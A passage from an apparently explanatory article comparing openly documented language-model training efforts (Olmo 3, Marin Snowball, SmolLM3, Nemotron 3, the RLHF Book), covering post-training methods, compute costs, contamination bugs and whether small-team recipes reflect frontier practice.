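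Ai2 also published the experiments behind the mixture. It trained a model on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, then added as many as 100,000 examples from one other source at a time. One source of precise instructions raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows such instructions, from 35.7% to 70.4%, but lowered the score on a programming benchmark from 35.4% to 25.0%. Ai2 included this source in the mixture, and the experiments show the tradeoff, which a table of subject totals would not.

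By the end of SFT, imitation had stopped helping. When Ai2 trained a 7B development model further on traces from Qwen3-32B, its average on ten benchmarks fell from 70.3% to 64.5%. Ai2 then used the same traces differently. It paired each one with a response to the same prompt from Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker model, and trained the development model to prefer the stronger response. The average rose to 72.9%. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss in its standard form:

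L = −log σ(β[log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

c is the chosen response and r the rejected one. π is the probability that the model now gives a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β sets how strongly the loss reacts, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The chosen response therefore has to be better than the rejected one, but it doesn't have to be better than what the model would write itself. This suits a small team because two open-weight models can produce the pairs without human judges.

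The reinforcement-learning step uses about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat. The algorithm is GRPO with most of the repairs from DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Before this step, Ai2 had the 7B model attempt each prompt eight times and removed the prompts it solved six or more times. The paper also lists changes that did not reliably help, including excluding responses that hit the length limit, which had added 6 points in the DAPO experiments.

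Because Ai2 tested the 32B model after every step, readers can see roughly what each one contributed.

| Benchmark | SFT | After DPO | After RL | After 21 more days of RL | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | 75.8% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 83.3% | 90.2% |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0% | 34.4% | 47.6% | 68.1% | 37.3% |
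| AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests) | 69.1% | 78.6% | 74.2% | 69.1% | 75.6% |

The extra 21 days of training helped a lot with mathematics and following precise instructions, but the score on everyday requests fell back to its level after SFT. Ai2 stopped because it ran out of computing power, and says performance had not fully levelled off.

Training the first 32B Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, which Ai2 estimates would cost $2.75 million. The base model took about 47 days and post-training took nine. That estimate covers only running the finished recipe, not the experiments on smaller models that produced it or the 21-day extension, which would cost about $226,000 at the same $2 per GPU-hour. While Ai2 was developing the 7B recipe, evaluation used 10% to 20% of its computing budget.

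The 7B model costs much less to train. One pass through the reinforcement-learning data first took 14 days on nine eight-GPU machines. After Ai2 improved its software, mainly by letting the machines that generate responses receive new weights without stopping, it took seven days on five machines, or about 6,700 GPU-hours and $13,000.

Ai2 also says that users can trace the model's reasoning back to its training data. Its OlmoTrace tool searches the data for passages that match the wording of a response. A match shows where the model could have seen a phrase, but not whether the passage caused the behaviour. The Gemini experiments suggest that only retraining can determine whether it did.

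At least one part of the process is hard to repeat because Ai2 chose between SFT checkpoints partly by asking "vibe-test" questions, with staff informally judging the model's answers.

### Marin

The Marin project, run by the nonprofit Open Athena with researchers at Stanford, documents its models while it trains them. Its experiments have public GitHub pages with code, data and discussion, where outsiders can comment before anyone knows whether the run will succeed. Marin has published retrospectives that describe its mistakes, first on its initial 8-billion-parameter model and then on a 32-billion-parameter base model trained in 2025.

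Marin's 32B retrospective mostly describes what went wrong. The team reused its 8B recipe, which had been stable. At 32B, the loss (the model's prediction error) kept jumping, and after 80,000 steps the team could no longer control it. Tighter limits on each update, a rebuilt optimiser state and a different optimiser did not fix the problem. The team then added QK-Norm, which normalises values inside the model's attention layers, and the jumps disappeared. The team had considered QK-Norm at the start but left it out, partly because a trial run at 70B had also been stable.

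Later the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The cause was contamination. An old copy of one dataset contained the test questions in a different format from the one Marin used for testing, and the model had learned the dataset's format so well that it did poorly on Marin's. Marin went back to an earlier checkpoint, replaced the mathematics data, fixed a fault in how it shuffled examples, and repeated about 1.1 trillion tokens of training. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. The case is useful because people usually look for contamination when a score seems too high, and here it lowered the score.

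Snowball, released in October 2026, is the first Marin model to get serious post-training. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 2 billion of its 67 billion parameters for each token, and it was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Feuer compares post-training to a hedge maze, and the project's map of more than 100 post-trained versions fits that description. The released model's lineage includes 14 of them, with 15 connections made by SFT, RLVR, merging and a form of preference training that works on final tokens. Most of the versions got worse on at least some benchmarks, even though each generation was better overall.

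The more than 85 other versions are the closest thing in any of these releases to a full record of failed runs. Outsiders also seem able to use the map. Two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley and one from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre made the first substantial contributions from outside Open Athena and Stanford. They are hardly typical outsiders, but they didn't need to join the organisation to take part.

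### How Snowball compares with GPT-OSS

Marin's public evaluation policy fixes how it tests its models, so that anyone can audit the results. Under this policy, Marin ranks Snowball and its peers on each benchmark and averages the ranks. A lower average is better, and Snowball's is 8.13, compared with 8.93 for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model.

To tell whether a gap like this could be luck, Marin uses the Nemenyi test. It gives a critical difference, the gap that two mean ranks must exceed:

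CD = q · √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

where k is the number of models, N is the number of benchmarks, and q is a constant from a statistical table that allows for the many pairs under comparison. At the usual 5% level, Feuer reports a critical difference of 4.14. Snowball's lead is less than a fifth of that, so the result gives no good reason to think Snowball is better. Because the critical difference shrinks with the square root of N, a lead of 0.80 would need about 27 times as many benchmarks to count as significant.

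The test doesn't show that the models are equal, either. A model four places behind GPT-OSS would also not have differed significantly from it. Ranks ignore margins, so losing a benchmark by one point can count the same as losing it by 30. Marin's phrase "GPT-OSS-level quality" is a fair rough description, but the evidence would also fit a model that is somewhat better or noticeably worse.

Marin estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The upper end fits the comparison, since OpenAI had released GPT-OSS just under 15 months earlier. When Marin adjusted the ranks for training compute, Snowball came first with a mean rank of 5.18, but its lead over the second-best model was again not significant. Feuer also calls the science behind the adjustment immature. If the adjustment is roughly right, a good part of the lag comes from less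 computing power rather than a worse recipe.

### SmolLM3 and the Smol Training Playbook

Hugging Face's SmolLM3, released in July 2025, has only 3 billion parameters. Its post-training was simpler than Olmo 3's because, as Ai2 notes, Hugging Face used SFT and preference training but no reinforcement learning.

Its main contribution to the published documentation is the *Smol Training Playbook*, a book-length guide that Hugging Face released that October. The guide begins with the question of whether to train a model at all, since fine-tuning an existing one is often enough. It then goes through the decisions behind SmolLM3 and recommends testing one change at a time on small runs before adopting it.

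The guide also reports that after about a trillion tokens of training, SmolLM3 was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same point. Hugging Face had split the model's layers across several GPUs, and a bug had started each part from the same random seed. The small test runs had not revealed the bug because they didn't require splitting the model. Hugging Face fixed it and restarted the training.

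The Playbook reports the compute used for experiments, debugging and the restart, which Ai2's cost estimate leaves out. This work took 161,280 GPU-hours, in addition to 276,480 for the main run. At $2 per GPU-hour, the main run cost about $553,000 and the other work about $323,000, so a team that budgeted only for the main run would be short by more than a third of the total.

### What NVIDIA releases with Nemotron 3

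Nemotron 3 Nano has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and NVIDIA pretrained it on 25 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). NVIDIA's launch announcement, also titled *Nemotron 3 Nano*, lists 13 million post-training samples, more than ten reinforcement-learning environments with over 900,000 tasks, and about 11,000 recorded attempts for studying the safety of agents. The release has nearly six times as many post-training samples as the 7B Dolci Think SFT set, and more than eight times as many tasks as the corresponding reinforcement-learning set.

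NVIDIA does hold some data back. Its *Model Overview* for Nano says it has released "major portions" of the fine-tuning corpus. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, where part of the data is available only on approval, NVIDIA's card lists 1.6 million translation examples from a proprietary collection, as well as purchased datasets. NVIDIA may not have the right to redistribute these. Anyone who needs to know exactly what is missing would have to get approval, download the files and compare them with the list.

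The list is useful even without the files. It includes SWE-bench Verified among the sources of one synthetic dataset, in which a model chooses between possible fixes for a software bug, and NVIDIA also reports Lightning's score on that benchmark (51.6%). The entry doesn't prove that the model saw the test tasks or their solutions in a form that helped it, but outsiders can use it to decide which dataset to check first. They couldn't do that if the developer had only described its data as "high-quality".

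### Lambert's RLHF Book

Lambert's RLHF Book documents common practice across many models. It reduces years of technical reports to a few standard recipes, from InstructGPT to the merged specialist models of 2026, and gives the equations and terms people use to discuss them. Reading the book first will make the Olmo 3 paper much easier for a newcomer to follow.

It is hard to keep a textbook current, though. Lambert said in November that recipes had changed more in the past year than in the three before it. Benchmarks change too. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, from the course accompanying the RLHF Book, describes how popular benchmarks reflect what developers were training for: chat in 2022 and 2023, then a wider range of skills, then hard mathematics and programming, and now long tasks inside real products. A team that copies Olmo 3's recipe and benchmarks will therefore be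 working mostly toward the goals of 2025.

### What a team with modest hardware could follow

| Project | What it adds to the record | Published compute or cost | What one or two eight-GPU machines could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Data, code and checkpoints for every stage | $2.75 million for the first 32B Think model | Repeat single post-training steps on the 7B model, or parts of them |
| Marin Snowball | Decisions and abandoned versions, recorded as they happened | A tenth of Marin 32B's pretraining compute | Run the model, and train it with memory-saving methods |
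| SmolLM3 and the Playbook | Reasons for decisions, bugs, and the cost of experiments | About 438,000 GPU-hours, with experiments | Repeat small tests, and post-train the 3B model |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Large sets of examples, tasks and environments | 25 trillion tokens of pretraining | Train a small model on part of the data |
| RLHF Book | Standard methods and vocabulary | None | Learn the methods, but find the data elsewhere |

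None of these teams' models could be rebuilt from scratch on two machines. Hardware is a bigger obstacle than staffing. One person kept the Marin 32B run going on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), but that person had a very large block of Google's TPU chips.

Post-training is more realistic because intermediate checkpoints are available. With Olmo 3's 7B model, a group can start from Ai2's SFT checkpoint, change the preference data and compare its result with Ai2's next checkpoint, without repeating any of the earlier stages.

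Memory limits the choice of model. Ordinary full training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. A 7B model therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, which fits easily on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs (640 gigabytes in all). Snowball needs more than 1,000 gigabytes, because all 67 billion parameters have to be in memory even though only 2 billion are active at a time. It takes little compute to run for its size, but it is awkward for a small group to retrain, and Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3 are better starting points for such a group.

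### Whether small-model recipes represent frontier practice

A team that follows one of these recipes may not learn much about how the largest companies train their models. In the Interconnects interview, Lambert says that Tülu 3 was simpler than the companies' 2024 recipes but probably produced similar results. He thinks the recipes diverged after that, because Ai2 added reasoning to its existing recipe for Olmo 3, which was easier than rebuilding it around reinforcement learning but left less room for improvement.

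Most leading recipes dropped DPO, the preference step, after DeepSeek-R1, but Ai2 found it helpful. On the 7B model, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 71.9%, and adding DPO between them raised this to 74.1%, with one run of each. Lambert suggests that both sides may be right. Olmo 3 learns from the outputs of other companies' models, which differ a lot from what its base model would write, and DPO corrects some of the problems this causes. A company that makes its SFT data with its own models has fewer of these problems to correct. If so, Ai2's result is a good reason to use DPO when distilling from an outside model, as most small teams do, but it is weak evidence that DPO would help a frontier lab.

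Timbers is less sure that the companies had good reasons. He thinks they made some of these changes more because of fashion than because of careful ablations, and he points out that NVIDIA got large gains on Nemotron 3 Super from an older kind of preference-based training. Not all large companies use complicated recipes, either. Lambert and Timbers describe Microsoft's recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 as conservative, and Timbers approves because he has seen several projects fail after changing too many things at once.

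Lambert also doubts that a DeepSeek-style recipe, which starts with reinforcement learning, is useful at Olmo's sizes, which he puts at roughly 7 to 30 billion parameters. Timbers calls this a good point. Neither cites a direct test, but DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters supports them, since distillation clearly beat reinforcement learning there. If he is right, a small team could ignore the frontier recipe without losing much, but it also couldn't learn much about that recipe from its own experiments.

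In pretraining, at least, small runs can predict the performance of much larger models. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that Marin's scaling laws predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. A 129-billion-parameter model performed within 1% of a prediction that the team had published in advance. Marin also uses small runs to choose the training data for large ones. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) explains that the team sorted its text into 200 groups by topic and quality, trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures, and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark results from the mixture. Marin used the results for its largest model yet, which has 535 billion parameters.

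Ai2 also developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and applied it to the 32B with little change. Small models are often no better than chance on hard benchmarks, so Ai2 needed another way to compare them. It measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(answer) / length of the answer in bytes

Suppose the correct answer is 4 bytes long. A model that gives it a probability of 1/256 scores 8/4 = 2 bits per byte, and one that gives it 1/16 scores 4/4 = 1. Both models would rarely write the correct answer, but the lower score shows that the second is closer to doing so.

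These successes are mostly about loss and similar measures, which change smoothly as models grow. Post-training has been less predictable. Ai2 says the theory is less developed, particularly for reinforcement learning, so it has to search for good settings again with each base model. In the OpenThoughts experiments, checking the answers hurt a 7B student and helped a 32B one. In ScaleRL, a larger batch looked worse in short runs and better in long ones. Even in pretraining, Marin had trouble at 32B that its 8B recipe had not revealed. Small experiments are therefore useful for choosing pretraining data and ruling out bad ideas, but a post-training setting that works best at 7B still needs to be tested at larger sizes.

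The growth of post-training weakens the case further, because it shifts computing power from pretraining, which small runs predict well, to post-training, which they predict badly. Ai2 spent about five days on the 32B base model for every day on post-training. In a SemiAnalysis estimate that Lambert cites, Anthropic and OpenAI use almost eight times as much computing power for post-training as for pretraining by the end of 2026. Some of that goes to work that small runs barely include, such as tasks that last for hours and language models that grade the results. Lambert also cites OpenAI's figure of about 20% extra computing power for monitoring what its models write as they reason. He thinks complete frontier post-training is becoming inaccessible, as pretraining was at the start of 2023, though he believes enough funding could solve this.

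Small groups can still study parts of the newer recipes. Timbers says that on-policy distillation takes only a few changes to existing reinforcement-learning code, so a university could study how two or three small specialist models merge. It is unknown whether the result would hold for ten large ones.

Marin is the most ambitious public attempt to close the gap. It has grown from one full-time employee to ten in a year, and its 535B run uses GPUs donated by the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The team expected pretraining to finish on 1 December 2026. It will then have to post-train a model with more than ten times Snowball's active parameters, using whatever tasks it can find or make. Hall, who works on the project, has warned that no public stock of such tasks exists.
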